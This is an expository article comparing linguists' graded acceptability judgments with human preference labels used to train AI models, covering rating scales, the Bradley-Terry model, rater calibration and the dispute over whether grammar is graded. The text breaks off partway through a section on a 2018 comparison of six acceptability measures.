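# Graded acceptability judgments and the calibration of preference labels for AI output

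## What acceptability ratings and preference labels are

An acceptability rating is a speaker's report of how good or bad a sentence sounds. Linguists have collected these ratings for decades as evidence about grammar. A preference label records which of two AI outputs a person judged better, and AI developers collect these labels to train and compare their systems. The two practices developed separately, but in both, people are often unsure. Many sentences strike people as neither good nor bad, and many pairs of AI answers have no clear winner, so whoever collects the judgments has to decide how much of that uncertainty to record and how to interpret it.

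### Judging sentences

In linguistics, an informant is a person, usually a native speaker, who judges sentences of a language. The linguist presents a sentence, sometimes with its intended meaning, and the informant says whether it is a possible thing to say. Recordings of ordinary speech are a poor substitute for these judgments. Schütze (1996) points out that some constructions of interest rarely occur in speech, that slips of the tongue are hard to tell from normal usage, and that recordings don't show which strings of words fall outside the language.

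In print, linguists put a star before a sentence that speakers reject and a question mark before a doubtful one. A good sentence gets no mark. Three English questions show the range:

- Who did you say kissed Harriet?
- ?Who did you say that kissed Harriet?
- *Who did you ask whether loves Mary?

The first is unremarkable and the last is hardly English. Anyone can understand the middle one, but it is not quite right, and many speakers would drop the *that*. Schütze reports a 1987 survey in which the linguist Nicholas Sobin asked 42 people without linguistic training to sort sentences into ones they might say themselves, ones they would not be surprised to hear from somebody else, and ones that sounded odd. They rejected sentences of the *whether* type 97.6% of the time. They rejected the *that* type only 17.5% of the time and answered "I might say it" 45.2% of the time, which leaves about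 37% in the middle category. Several theories of syntax had assumed that both types were equally bad for everyone, and marking both with a star had hidden the large difference between them.

The marks have never had fixed meanings. The linguist Fred Householder, who took credit and blame for introducing the star around 1958, was complaining by 1973 that it could mean "I would never say this", "nobody says this" or "other people say this, but not in my dialect". The question mark is worse, because some authors use it when each speaker finds the sentence middling, and others use it when some speakers accept the sentence and the rest reject it.

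Avery Andrews was unusual in defining his symbols. In a 1990 study of Icelandic, he used six grades, from a tick for "completely acceptable and natural", through combinations of question marks and stars, to a double star for "horrible". Between 12 and 17 speakers rated 20 sentences. Only three sentences got the tick from everyone, and only two got a star or double star from everyone. Andrews had picked subtle points of verb agreement, so the proportion of unclear cases doesn't represent Icelandic as a whole, but it fairly represents what happens when linguists ask about the sentences they argue over.

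### Acceptability and grammaticality

Linguists use acceptability ratings as indirect evidence about grammar. Following Noam Chomsky, they distinguish acceptability (how good a sentence sounds to a speaker) from grammaticality (whether the sentence conforms to the speaker's mental grammar). Grammaticality is one of many influences on acceptability, along with memory, plausibility and sentence length.

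The two can come apart in both directions. Schütze gives this pair:

- The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack.
- The patient the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack.

In the first sentence, the clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. Each of the three subjects has a verb, so the sentence is grammatical. The second sentence is ungrammatical because it has three subjects but only two verbs. Yet people often accept the second and reject the first, apparently because they lose count of the subjects partway through.

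Speakers cannot consciously inspect their own grammar. Schütze and Sprouse's *Judgment Data* describes them as reporting a percept, much as people report loudness or pain. Bross (2019), in *Acceptability Ratings in Linguistics*, compares this to intelligence testing. Testers infer intelligence from performance on particular exercises, and they set many because any one exercise can go wrong for all sorts of reasons. Bross likewise recommends asking several people about several sentences built on the same pattern, since one informant may have a slightly different grammar from the next, be tired, or dislike a sentence about dogs because they prefer cats. Acceptability clearly comes in degrees, though linguists still dispute whether grammaticality itself does.

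### Judging AI output

AI developers turned to human judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one or specify what makes it good, and a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this difference.

A rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, often from the same language model, and picks the better answer. The rater may also state how strong the preference is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie, which the AI developer Anthropic used in early work on its Claude models. In that work, as in others, the developers discarded the strength and kept only which answer won. The label is purely relative,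 so even if both answers are wrong, the rater still picks the less wrong one.

From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number for a given prompt and answer. The reward model scores both answers in a pair, and training adjusts it so that the chosen answer tends to come out higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons:

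$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. If $r_A$ is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, A has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score alone does not show whether an answer is good.

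The formula can recover graded scores from one-bit labels, but only by pooling them. If a hundred raters judge a pair and 73 choose A, the labels imply a score difference of about 1. If a single rater chooses A, the label doesn't show whether A is slightly better or much better, so the reward model has to estimate the margin from similar pairs. Some training methods also use the rater's stated strength of preference, which gives the reward model more information if those strengths are meaningful.

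The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Developers also use pairwise judgments to compare finished systems. On Arena, a public website, a user sees answers from two models and picks one or declares a tie. An analyst can then fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to estimate a single score for each system, and rank the systems by those scores.

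### Human labels in 2026

Human raters are no longer the only source of such signals. A program can judge answers that have a checkable property. Lambert's examples are correct answers in mathematics and a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. If an answer has no such property, a developer can ask another language model to judge it, or ask experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. People or AI judges can then apply the rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains where no automatic check exists.

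Developers still use human preference labels alongside these methods, according to their documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A July summary of the training content for Google's Gemini models (Google, 2026) includes human-preference data in the later stage of training, as did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* the year before.

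OpenAI's documents are less specific. The GPT-5.6 system card refers to data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, which would cover preference labels and much else. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data, interactions with its products, and material that vendors and experienced professionals created, but doesn't mention preferences. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI attributes part of an improvement in alignment to its grading during reinforcement learning, but the grader could be a person, a reward model, an AI judge or a program.

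So at least two of the leading developers still collect human preferences, though Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. But even a developer who relies heavily on AI judges needs some human judgments to check whether the AI judges can be trusted.

### Rater calibration, label calibration and validity

People who talk about "calibrating" preference labels can mean quite different things, and a fix for one problem may leave the others untouched.

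Rater calibration means adjusting ratings so that the same number means the same thing from different raters. One rater may choose "much better" whenever they see any difference, while another saves it for cases where one answer is useless, so their labels differ even when they have the same opinion. Linguists have the same problem when one informant uses all of a seven-point scale and another never goes below 3.

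Label calibration is the match between a label's stated strength and the chance that a repeat judgment, or another rater, would agree with it. Suppose that second raters confirm 60% of the labels marked "slightly better" and 90% of those marked "much better". Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to reward differences of about 0.4 and 2.2, so a developer could treat a "much better" label as evidence of a gap more than five times as large. If second raters confirmed both kinds equally often, the stated strengths would provide no information about the size of the gap, even if the raters had chosen them carefully.

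A rating is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Raters can agree with one another and state their confidence accurately while all rewarding the wrong thing, such as length or a confident tone. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is an acceptable English sentence but a wrong answer. Linguists distinguish acceptability from grammaticality, which helps them remember that the rating is different from the thing they care about. Preference training has a weaker safeguard because the label is both evidence about quality and the training target, so the model will learn whatever the raters rewarded.

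Validity is also the hardest of these properties to test, because an independent measure of quality is usually missing. Yang and colleagues therefore varied the quality deliberately, prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal work products for 30 tasks at three levels. Practising attorneys then judged the results, both by rubric and by pairwise comparison. Rankings from the comparisons had a mean correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rubric scores, and the rubrics took more than twice as long. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience had found the differences realistic, but the test shows only that comparisons pick up what the prompts changed, which may not be everything a client would care about. The comparisons produced a fairly accurate ranking even though the individual judgments were not very reliable. On the study's measure of agreement per judgment, they matched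 the intended order only 67% of the time, against 54% for the rubrics.

### Two ways to use linguistics

Linguists' experience with sentences could help with preference labels in two ways, and the case for each rests on different assumptions.

One proposal is for AI developers to borrow methods from linguists, who have tried different response scales, used anchor items (sentences with a known typical rating, shown to every rater), asked people the same question twice, and developed statistics for ratings that cluster at one end of a scale. A developer could apply all of these methods to AI answers without showing raters any test sentences. The proposal assumes only that judging answers resembles judging sentences in the relevant ways, for instance that raters drift or use scales unevenly in both tasks, and the developer can check this on the AI labels themselves.

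The other proposal is to use people's sentence ratings to correct their ratings of AI output. A rater would first score some sentences with known typical ratings. If the rater's scores averaged a point below those ratings, the developer would add a point to that rater's scores for AI answers. This assumes that a rater is equally severe in both tasks. In a pairwise choice, a uniformly harsh rater marks both answers down equally and still prefers the same one, so the correction could matter only for scores given to single answers or, in a more elaborate form, for the point at which a rater moves from "slightly" to "much" better.

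Sobin's survey illustrates a further difficulty. Someone who readily accepts "Who did you say that kissed Harriet?" may be a lenient rater, or may speak a variety of English in which the sentence is fine. In the second case the high rating is accurate, and lowering that person's scores for AI answers because of it would introduce an error. A developer who wanted to try the correction would have to choose sentences on which speakers' grammars agree, then show that the adjusted scores predict other raters' judgments of AI answers better than the raw scores do.

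## What a middling rating can mean

If a sentence's average acceptability rating is near either end of the scale, most raters must have given it similar ratings. An average near the middle can arise in several ways. Each rater may find the sentence middling. Some raters may firmly accept it while others firmly reject it. Or individual raters may waver, rating the same sentence high one day and low the next.

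### Ten raters with a mean of 4

Suppose ten raters judge a sentence on a scale from 1 (completely unnatural) to 7 (completely natural). A month later, when they have forgotten their answers, they judge it again.

| Source of the average | First ratings, raters A to J | Second ratings, raters A to J | Mean each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate case | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 4 |
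| Two camps | 2 2 2 2 2 6 6 6 6 6 | 2 2 2 2 2 6 6 6 6 6 | 4 |
| Wavering | 2 6 6 2 6 2 2 6 2 6 | 6 6 2 2 2 6 2 6 6 2 | 4 |

The first ratings are enough to identify the intermediate case, since nobody in the other rows gives a 4. We need the second ratings to tell the two camps from the waverers, because both rows start with five 2s and five 6s. Everyone in the two camps repeats their answer, while six of the ten waverers change theirs. Real ratings would be messier, and a single sentence could easily produce a mixture of all three patterns.

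Suppose the raters can only vote "natural" or "unnatural". The two camps split five to five, and so do the waverers. The raters who would have given a 4 have no reason to prefer either answer, so if each picks at random, five to five is again the most likely result. A five-to-five vote therefore fits all three rows. Repeating the vote would identify the camps, because their members would vote the same way again. It would not distinguish waverers from raters who steadily found the sentence middling, because about half of the raters would switch in either case.

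A comparison of two AI answers has the same ambiguity. On a seven-point scale, 1 might mean that answer A is much better, 4 that the two are equal, and 7 that answer B is much better. A mean of 4 could come from two equally good answers, from a dispute between raters who want brevity and raters who want detail, or from answers so long that nobody compares them reliably. If the raters split five to five when choosing the better answer, the Bradley-Terry model estimates a score difference of zero in all three cases.

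### Is grammar itself graded?

Linguists disagree about where the in-between cases come from, and in particular about whether a speaker's mental grammar has in-between values of its own.

Chomsky wrote in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) that "like acceptability, grammaticalness is, no doubt, a matter of degree", though he didn't think the two scales coincided. He ranked the requirements that words place on their neighbours, and a sentence was more deviant if it broke a higher-ranked one. The verb *admire* needs a subject that can have feelings, so "The teapot admired Ann" is odd. The verb *elapse* can't take an object at all, so "Ann elapsed the teapot" breaks a more basic requirement and sounds worse. Few linguists developed the idea, and most formal grammars either generate a sentence or don't.

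Keller (2000), in *Gradience in Grammar*, put the degrees back into the grammar. He ran experiments in English, German and Greek using magnitude estimation, a method in which people give each sentence any positive number in proportion to a reference sentence. Some violations were worse than others, and sentences got worse as violations accumulated. Keller therefore modelled the relative grammaticality of a sentence as a weighted sum of its violations, which one can write as

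$$G(S) = -\sum_i w_i\, v_i(S)$$

where $v_i(S)$ is the number of times sentence $S$ breaks constraint $i$, and $w_i$ is the cost of breaking it once. If one constraint has a cost of 1 and another a cost of 3, a sentence that breaks the milder one twice scores −2 and still beats a sentence that breaks the other once. Keller estimated the costs from people's ratings, and the fitted model went on to predict ratings outside the data he had used to fit it.

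He also distinguished soft constraints, whose violation is mild and can depend on context, from hard constraints, whose violation is serious in any context. In *Gradience in Linguistic Data*, Sorace and Keller (2004) illustrate the contrast with Italian, German and other languages in which some verbs form the perfect tense with *be* and others with *have*. Speakers strongly prefer *be* with verbs such as *arrive*, but their preference is weaker or absent with verbs that describe a state. So the same speakers can be firm about one part of the grammar and indecisive about another. Sorace and Keller regard the usual yes/no classification as an idealisation and think linguists would learn more by giving it up.

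Linguists who think grammar is categorical reply that a yes/no grammar can produce graded ratings if other things also affect the rating. These include plausibility and memory load, as in the sentence about the patient and the nurse. *Decomposing gradience*, a chapter that draws on studies of German word order, adds the setting in which people make the judgment. The blog post *degrees of grammaticality* (2015) compares acceptability to human height, which varies continuously although the genetic factors behind it are discrete.

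Sprouse (2007), in *Continuous Acceptability, Categorical Grammaticality, and Experimental Syntax*, looked for evidence that a yes/no grammar underlies graded ratings. Other researchers had found that people rate a grammatical construction higher after reading examples of it. Sprouse reasoned that this shouldn't happen with an ungrammatical construction, because the mind has no structure to reuse. He tested four constructions that break English rules against moving a question word out of certain clauses, such as "Who did you leave the party because Mary kissed?" Each construction had its own group of 17 to 24 students, who saw it 10 or 14 times. Their ratings did not rise significantly, but groups that small could miss a modest rise.

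Sprouse's other experiment used magnitude estimation, which has no built-in line between good and bad. One group of students gave higher numbers to "What did you doubt the claim that Jesse invented?" than to "What did Sarah claim she wrote the article and?". For another group, Sprouse made a sentence of the *and* type the reference. This group rated only the grammatical filler sentences above it. The students had apparently treated the reference as a ceiling for bad sentences, so they were drawing a line that was not in the instructions. But they also rated some bad sentences reliably lower than others, so a line between good and bad is compatible with degrees on either side of it.

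### Sentences damaged by translation

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2014), in *Measuring Gradience in Speakers' Grammaticality Judgements*, thought that the categorical side had relied on too few examples, all constructed by linguists. Judgments of height would also look categorical if everyone in the sample were very tall or very short. Lau et al. wanted a large set of sentences with many kinds of fault that they hadn't chosen themselves.

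They took 600 sentences from the British National Corpus and used Google Translate to turn each one into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and then back into English. From the originals and each set of back-translations they kept 500 sentences of 8 to 25 words, which gave 2,500 in all. The damage ranged from a slightly wrong word to word salad. In a later paper, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, printed all five versions of a sentence about Native American hunters. These fragments give an idea of the damage, with the mean rating of each full sentence on a scale from 1 to 4:

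| Route | Fragment | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | "their firepower was deadly" | 3.69 |
| Through Spanish | "their firepower was mortal" | 3.00 |
| Through Norwegian | "their firepower fatal" | 2.40 |
| Through Chinese | "When the Indians to hunt" | 1.79 |
| Through Japanese | "firepower they were fatal" | 1.18 |

Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the sentences for naturalness in three ways. One task offered only "natural" and "unnatural". Another had a four-point scale from "extremely unnatural" to "extremely natural". The third used a slider with 100 hidden points, which took people much longer, so Lau and colleagues used it for only 250 sentences. Every batch of five sentences included an undamaged original, and the researchers rejected workers who often gave the originals low ratings or who rated nearly everything highly. About 70% of workers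 passed on the shorter scales and 43% on the slider. After this filtering, each sentence had about 14 ratings in the two-option task and 10 in each of the others.

The mean ratings from the different tasks were almost interchangeable. The correlation (where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match) was 0.92 between the yes/no and four-point means, 0.93 between the yes/no and slider means, and 0.94 between the four-point and slider means. Sentence length correlated only weakly with the ratings (between −0.09 and −0.13), so length-related memory load is unlikely to explain much of the variation among sentences of this length.

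This is encouraging for a developer who needs only an average score per item, because a dozen or so yes/no answers gave nearly the same result as finer ratings. But the correlations do very little to settle the dispute about grammar. In the yes/no task, a sentence can get a middling mean only if people disagree about it, and as Lau and colleagues recognised, averages could vary smoothly even if every individual makes binary judgments.

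Lau and colleagues looked at how often individual workers chose the middle of the scale when rating sentences. Workers might do that simply because the options were there, so the researchers also had them rate 50 photographs from female to male and 50 drawings of people from very thin to very fat. Workers seldom used the middle for gender but often used it for body weight, and the sentence ratings looked much more like the body-weight ratings.

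The intermediate answers are good evidence against two firm camps as a general explanation, because members of a firm camp would avoid the middle. They are weaker evidence that naturalness is graded like body weight. The drawings were chosen to cover the whole range of bodies, while the photographs may have included few ambiguous faces. The four-point scales for bodies and sentences ran from "extremely" thin to "extremely" fat and from "extremely" unnatural to "extremely" natural, which implies degrees, while the gender scale ran from just "female" to "male". The analysis also didn't compare a worker's repeated ratings of the same sentence, so some of the intermediate answers could have come from people who would answer differently next time.

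### Odd numbers and sentences with several faults

People will also give graded answers about properties that have no degrees. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate how well various items exemplified a category. People gave graded answers for sports and vehicles, as expected, but also for odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. In research of this kind, people judge 400 to be a better even number than 798. The two numbers are equally even, so graded answers cannot prove that the property behind them is graded.

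In their 2016 paper, Lau and colleagues replaced the photographs with numbers. Workers rated 21 numbers on a slider from "definitely odd" to "definitely even", and very few of the answers fell in the middle. The two findings are compatible if people answer the question they are asked. People asked how good an example 798 is may think about typical even numbers, but with a slider between odd and even they may only consider whether 798 divides by two. "How natural is this sentence?" is arguably closer to the question about good examples. The comparison with numbers shows that sentence ratings don't behave like ratings of whether a number is odd or even, but Lau and colleagues accept that graded acceptability does not establish graded grammar.

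The translated sentences create a separate problem because one sentence can have several faults. The version that went through Japanese, for example, has broken syntax and also makes little sense. If each rule is either broken or not, and each violation lowers the rating a little, sentences with zero to six violations would fill the whole scale. Keller's finding that violations accumulate makes this quite plausible, although he used it to argue for a graded grammar.

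Textbook examples are a better test, because linguists tend to write short sentences with a single fault. In the 2014 study, Lau and colleagues collected ratings for 100 sentences from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, half of them starred. The starred sentences mostly scored low and the others high, but the scores in both groups spread over several points of the scale.

Some of those sentences might have been odd in meaning as well as syntax, so for the 2016 paper Lau and colleagues filtered a larger set. Five native speakers with linguistic training marked which of 219 textbook sentences had an odd meaning or would be strange to say. They agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lau and colleagues used a statistical model of the annotators' reliability to select 179 sentences whose labels could be trusted, then removed the odd and very short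 ones, which left 133. New workers still gave graded ratings and found some starred sentences quite natural and some unstarred ones very unnatural.

An accumulation of faults therefore cannot explain all of the gradience, although the filter relies on annotators who disagreed so much that some odd meanings may have got through. The result also does not show that the remaining differences belong to the grammar. Some faults may make a sentence's meaning harder to work out than others do, and a categorical grammarian would attribute that difference to processing.

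### Where the dispute stands

The main reply from defenders of categorical grammar is that the gradience is real but unimportant. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) plotted mean ratings for hundreds of sentence types from Adger's textbook and the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and saw no break between good and bad. They regard the gradience as a nuisance that comes from sentence processing, meaning and the rating task. An experimenter can remove much of it by comparing two sentences that differ only in the grammatical property of interest, since the effects of everything they share cancel out. This doesn't work with back-translated sentences, because each one differs from its original in several ways.

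Lau and colleagues went on to argue that language models, which assign probabilities to strings of words, could serve as graded grammars if their scores were corrected for sentence length and word frequency. Sprouse and colleagues tested two of these models on the linguists' examples. The models' scores accounted for 13 to 31% of the variation in mean ratings. Yes/no labels taken from the linguists' stars and question marks accounted for 61% of the variation for the journal examples and 75% for the textbook examples.

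Lappin and Lau, in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, answered that these labels are human judgments, so the comparison only measures how well a linguist's judgments predict everyone else's. Treating the labels as the output of a categorical grammar, they argued, assumes what is in dispute. No one had built a categorical grammar that could classify the test sentences. The objection is fair, and Sprouse and colleagues concede that no existing theory derives graded acceptability from a categorical grammar. But a yes/no label that captures most of the variation is also hard to dismiss. Each side has part of an explanation, but neither has a complete model of how people arrive at a rating.

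Later experiments show that factors outside the grammar can push ratings towards the middle. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews studies in which people rated sentences after reading a passage. They rated bad sentences higher and good ones lower, even when the passage was unrelated to the sentence. Lappin and his colleagues attribute this mainly to cognitive load, since interpreting the passage leaves people less attention for the form of the next sentence. A relevant passage also helps people make sense of a damaged sentence, which raises the low ratings further. A separate analysis ruled out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again, as the explanation.

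In a 2026 study, Jang and colleagues replaced the passages with pictures. The effect nearly disappeared in people, but it appeared in the ratings of AI models that process both images and text. Lappin still leaves open whether grammaticality is binary.

### What someone labelling AI output needs to know

Linguists need to know whether a graded or a categorical system produced the ratings, because they are studying the grammar. A developer who wants to know which answer people prefer, and how firmly, can use the ratings without settling that question.

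The findings about odd numbers do matter when the developer wants to measure a yes/no property. If raters are asked how correct 409 is as the answer to 17 × 24, they may well call it nearly right, because it is only one away from 408. That may be a sensible judgment of closeness, but the answer is still wrong. For such properties, the developer should ask a yes/no question or check the answer with a program, and keep the graded scale for qualities such as clarity.

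The cause of a middling average matters because it affects what the developer should do next. If raters find two answers equally good, equal scores are right and more labels will only confirm them. If half the raters strongly prefer a short answer and the other half a thorough one, equal scores match nobody's opinion, and the developer needs to find out why the raters disagree. If individual raters keep changing their minds, more time or more raters might reveal a real difference that didn't show up in a single hurried vote.

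Pooled scores don't show whether raters were divided or undecided. In one test, Sprouse and colleagues arranged the five words of Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in all 120 possible orders. People saw two orders at a time and picked the more acceptable. The Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, turned four votes on each of the 7,140 pairs into a graded score for every order. Every response was a single bit, so the grades came from pooling, as they do in a reward model trained on one-bit labels. To distinguish division from indecision, the developer has to keep the individual ratings and a record of who gave them.

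Like the back-translated sentences, AI answers can have several faults at once. An answer may be accurate but rude, or friendly with a mistake in the third paragraph, and a middling overall rating doesn't show which fault lowered it. Controlled pairs can help, as they do in syntax. If a developer changes only the tone of an answer, the difference between the two versions' ratings measures the effect of tone on that answer's rating.

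Raters of AI output often read a long conversation before judging an answer, and the passage experiments suggest that this alone could pull their ratings towards the middle. Those experiments used single sentences, so the effect may be larger or smaller for whole answers. A developer could test this by showing the same answers to some raters after a short conversation and to others after a long one that contains the same request. If the ratings are closer together after the long conversation, the reading load probably caused some of the apparent ties, and the answers may differ more than their labels do.

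## Choosing the response format

Raters can report only what the response format allows, and each format leaves out something different.

Suppose someone asks an AI system how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answers A and B both recommend cold water and a mild detergent, but B takes three paragraphs to get there. Another pair of answers is much worse. C recommends a very hot wash, which would shrink the jumper, and D recommends chlorine bleach, which dissolves wool. One rater might record the same opinions in six formats like this:

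| Format | Two good answers | Two bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no ("Is this acceptable?") | A yes, B yes | C no, D no |
| Forced choice | A | C |
| Likert scale, 1 to 7 | A 6, B 5 | C 2, D 1 |
| Slider, 0 to 100 | A 84, B 77 | C 15, D 6 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference answer = 100 | A 160, B 140 | C 30, D 10 |
| Comparison with a stated strength | A slightly better | C slightly better |

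Yes/no judgments distinguish a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones, but they don't show which answer in either pair the rater preferred. Forced choice shows the preference but not whether the answers are good or bad. Adding a strength rating doesn't solve this, because a rater can choose "slightly better" for two good answers or two terrible ones.

### What each format keeps and loses

In a yes/no task, the rater sees one item at a time and accepts or rejects it. This is quick, and the share of raters who say yes can serve as a graded score. But Schütze and Sprouse point out that people may draw the line between yes and no in different places. One rater might accept answer B because the advice is right, and another might reject it for rambling. A rater's answers also don't distinguish between two items on the same side of that rater's line.

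Forced choice is better at detecting small differences because the rater compares the items directly. Schütze and Sprouse describe an analysis of 48 contrasts from a syntax textbook, with one judgment per person for each sentence type. For 95% of the contrasts, 11 people were enough to give forced choice an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while magnitude estimation needed 35. For the missing-verb effect (in the sentences about the patient and the nurse), magnitude estimation needed at least 78 people, and an earlier experiment with a rating scale had failed to find the effect. Like any one-bit label, though, a single forced choice shows neither how large the difference is nor where the two items stand overall.

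On a Likert scale, the rater gives each item one of a few ordered points. The ratings show roughly how good each item is and how far apart the items are. But the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5, and some people use only the top of the scale or only the middle. A rater who slightly prefers A may also give A and B the same number because the scale has no point in between. *Response Methods in Acceptability Experiments*, a 2021 handbook chapter, argues for more complex scales whose points are tied to example sentences.

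A slider lets the rater choose from many more points by moving a marker along a line, and the software records its position. A difference between 84 and 77 could be a real preference or an imprecise hand movement. Lau and colleagues found that the slider took much longer and produced nearly the same averages. Sam Featherston's similar "thermometer" task, which Schütze and Sprouse also describe, gives the rater two reference sentences with fixed values, such as 20 and 40, much like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. A sentence halfway between them in acceptability gets 30.

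In a comparison with a stated strength, the rater picks the better item and says how much better it is, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. This adds information about the size of the gap, but raters may differ in how they use the strength labels as much as they do with a Likert scale.

### Magnitude estimation

For a while, many linguists thought magnitude estimation could avoid these compromises. The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens had people judge loudness and brightness by giving numbers in proportion to what they sensed. Ellen Gurman Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace proposed using the method for sentences in *Magnitude Estimation of Linguistic Acceptability* (1996). If a rater gives a reference sentence 100, they give 200 to a sentence that sounds twice as good and 50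 to one that sounds half as good. The scale has no top, and raters can always choose a number between two others.

Bard and colleagues argued that ordinary scales were too crude "to capture the information that could be made available". They used magnitude estimation to detect fine differences in how Italian speakers choose between *be* and *have* as the auxiliary verb. Keller (2003) noted in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* that, within a few years, linguists were arguing that acceptability could be estimated in the same way as brightness and loudness. The proposal also came with a call for proper experiments, with many untrained raters and several versions of each sentence. Linguists who adopted the two together could easily have credited the new scale with improvements that came from the better experiments.

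Magnitude estimation asks raters to judge ratios, such as whether one sentence is twice as acceptable as another, and ratios need a true zero. 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. Loudness has a natural zero in silence, but nobody knows what a sentence with zero acceptability would be. In a 2008 conference abstract, *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, Sprouse argued that raters must therefore invent their own zero, which may hold only for one reference sentence. He reviewed about 20 experiments and found that results obtained with one reference sentence did not predict results with another.

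A more direct test is whether people's ratio judgments combine the way numerical ratios do. Suppose a listener makes a tone twice as loud, then makes the new tone three times as loud. Tripling first and doubling second should produce the same final tone, a property called commutativity. A single instruction to make the original tone six times as loud should also produce that final tone, a property called multiplicativity. If only commutativity holds, people do have a ratio scale in their heads, but their "twice" and "three times" don't correspond to the numbers 2 and 3.

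*On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (Weskott and Fanselow, 2011) describes a 2000 experiment in which people doubled and tripled the loudness of a tone. The order of the two steps made no difference. Together they should have made the tone six times as loud, but the result was quieter than the tone people produced when asked for five times the original loudness. In *A Test of the Cognitive Assumptions of Magnitude Estimation* (2011), Sprouse found that acceptability judgments were not even commutative, meaning that the order of the steps affected the result. Schütze and Sprouse suggest that people may treat magnitude estimation as a rating scale with no upper end. They also note that raters keep returning to a few round numbers, such as multiples of five or ten, and so make little use of the unlimited precision.

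Raters who can't produce true ratios might still provide finer information through magnitude estimates than through a seven-point scale. Weskott and Fanselow tested this with German word order. They used clauses such as "dass der Präsident den Scheich empfangen hat" ("that the president received the sheikh") and the same clause with the object first, which is grammatical but sounds marked out of context. Two groups of 48 students judged the sentences twice, two weeks apart. Both groups gave yes/no answers, but one also gave seven-point ratings and the other magnitude estimates.

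For each format, Weskott and Fanselow calculated how much of the variation in the sentences' average ratings came from word order. The figure was 95% for both sets of yes/no answers, 96% for the seven-point scale and 98% for magnitude estimation. With a subtler word-order difference, it was 91% and 83% for the two sets of yes/no answers, 92% for the seven-point scale and 96% for magnitude estimation. Magnitude estimation scored slightly higher both times, but the figures were already so high that no format could have done much better. The experiments are good evidence that simpler formats were sufficient for these contrasts, but weaker evidence that magnitude estimation never adds anything.

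In a further experiment with 24 students, word order explained 79% of the variation in seven-point ratings but only 54% in magnitude estimates in the by-rater analysis. Weskott and Fanselow, in *Variance and Informativity in Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (2008), had already recalculated the figures for the two-order experiments using half of the raters at a time. The seven-point figures fell by at most 3 percentage points, while the magnitude estimation figures fell by between 9 and 26. One group's yes/no figures fell by nearly 40 points in one of the halves, a result that Weskott and Fanselow set aside. So only the seven-point scale gave consistently similar figures with fewer raters.

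### Six measures of 300 sentences

Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, put most of these formats through the same test. They took 150 pairs of sentences that linguists had used in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, each with one sentence that the linguists considered better. This gave 300 sentences, drawn from a set that Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida had compiled in 2013. English speakers recruited online then did one of two pairs of tasks:

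- **Likert ratings and random pairs.** They rated single sentences with five buttons from "Bad" to "Good". They also chose the more acceptable of two sentences drawn at random from the 300.
- **Magnitude estimation and chosen pairs.** They gave sentences numbers relative to "Who said that my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?", which had a value of 100. They also chose between the two sentences of a linguist's pair.

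Both choice tasks also offered "These two sentences are equally acceptable", so neither was a strict forced choice.

The researchers analysed the magnitude estimates in two ways. They also analysed the random pairs in two ways, as simple win rates and with a statistical model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, so the four tasks produced six measures. After exclusions, 135 people did each combination of tasks, played a spot-the-difference game, and then judged the same items again. New groups of 127 and 137 people did the tasks once. The game was meant to stop people from remembering their answers, but the session took little more than half an hour, so some may still have remembered them.

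For each measure, the researchers tested whether it showed a statistically significant difference between the two sentences in each of the 150 pairs. They counted the pairs that stayed undecided, and the pairs for which the verdict changed when the same people or new people judged them:

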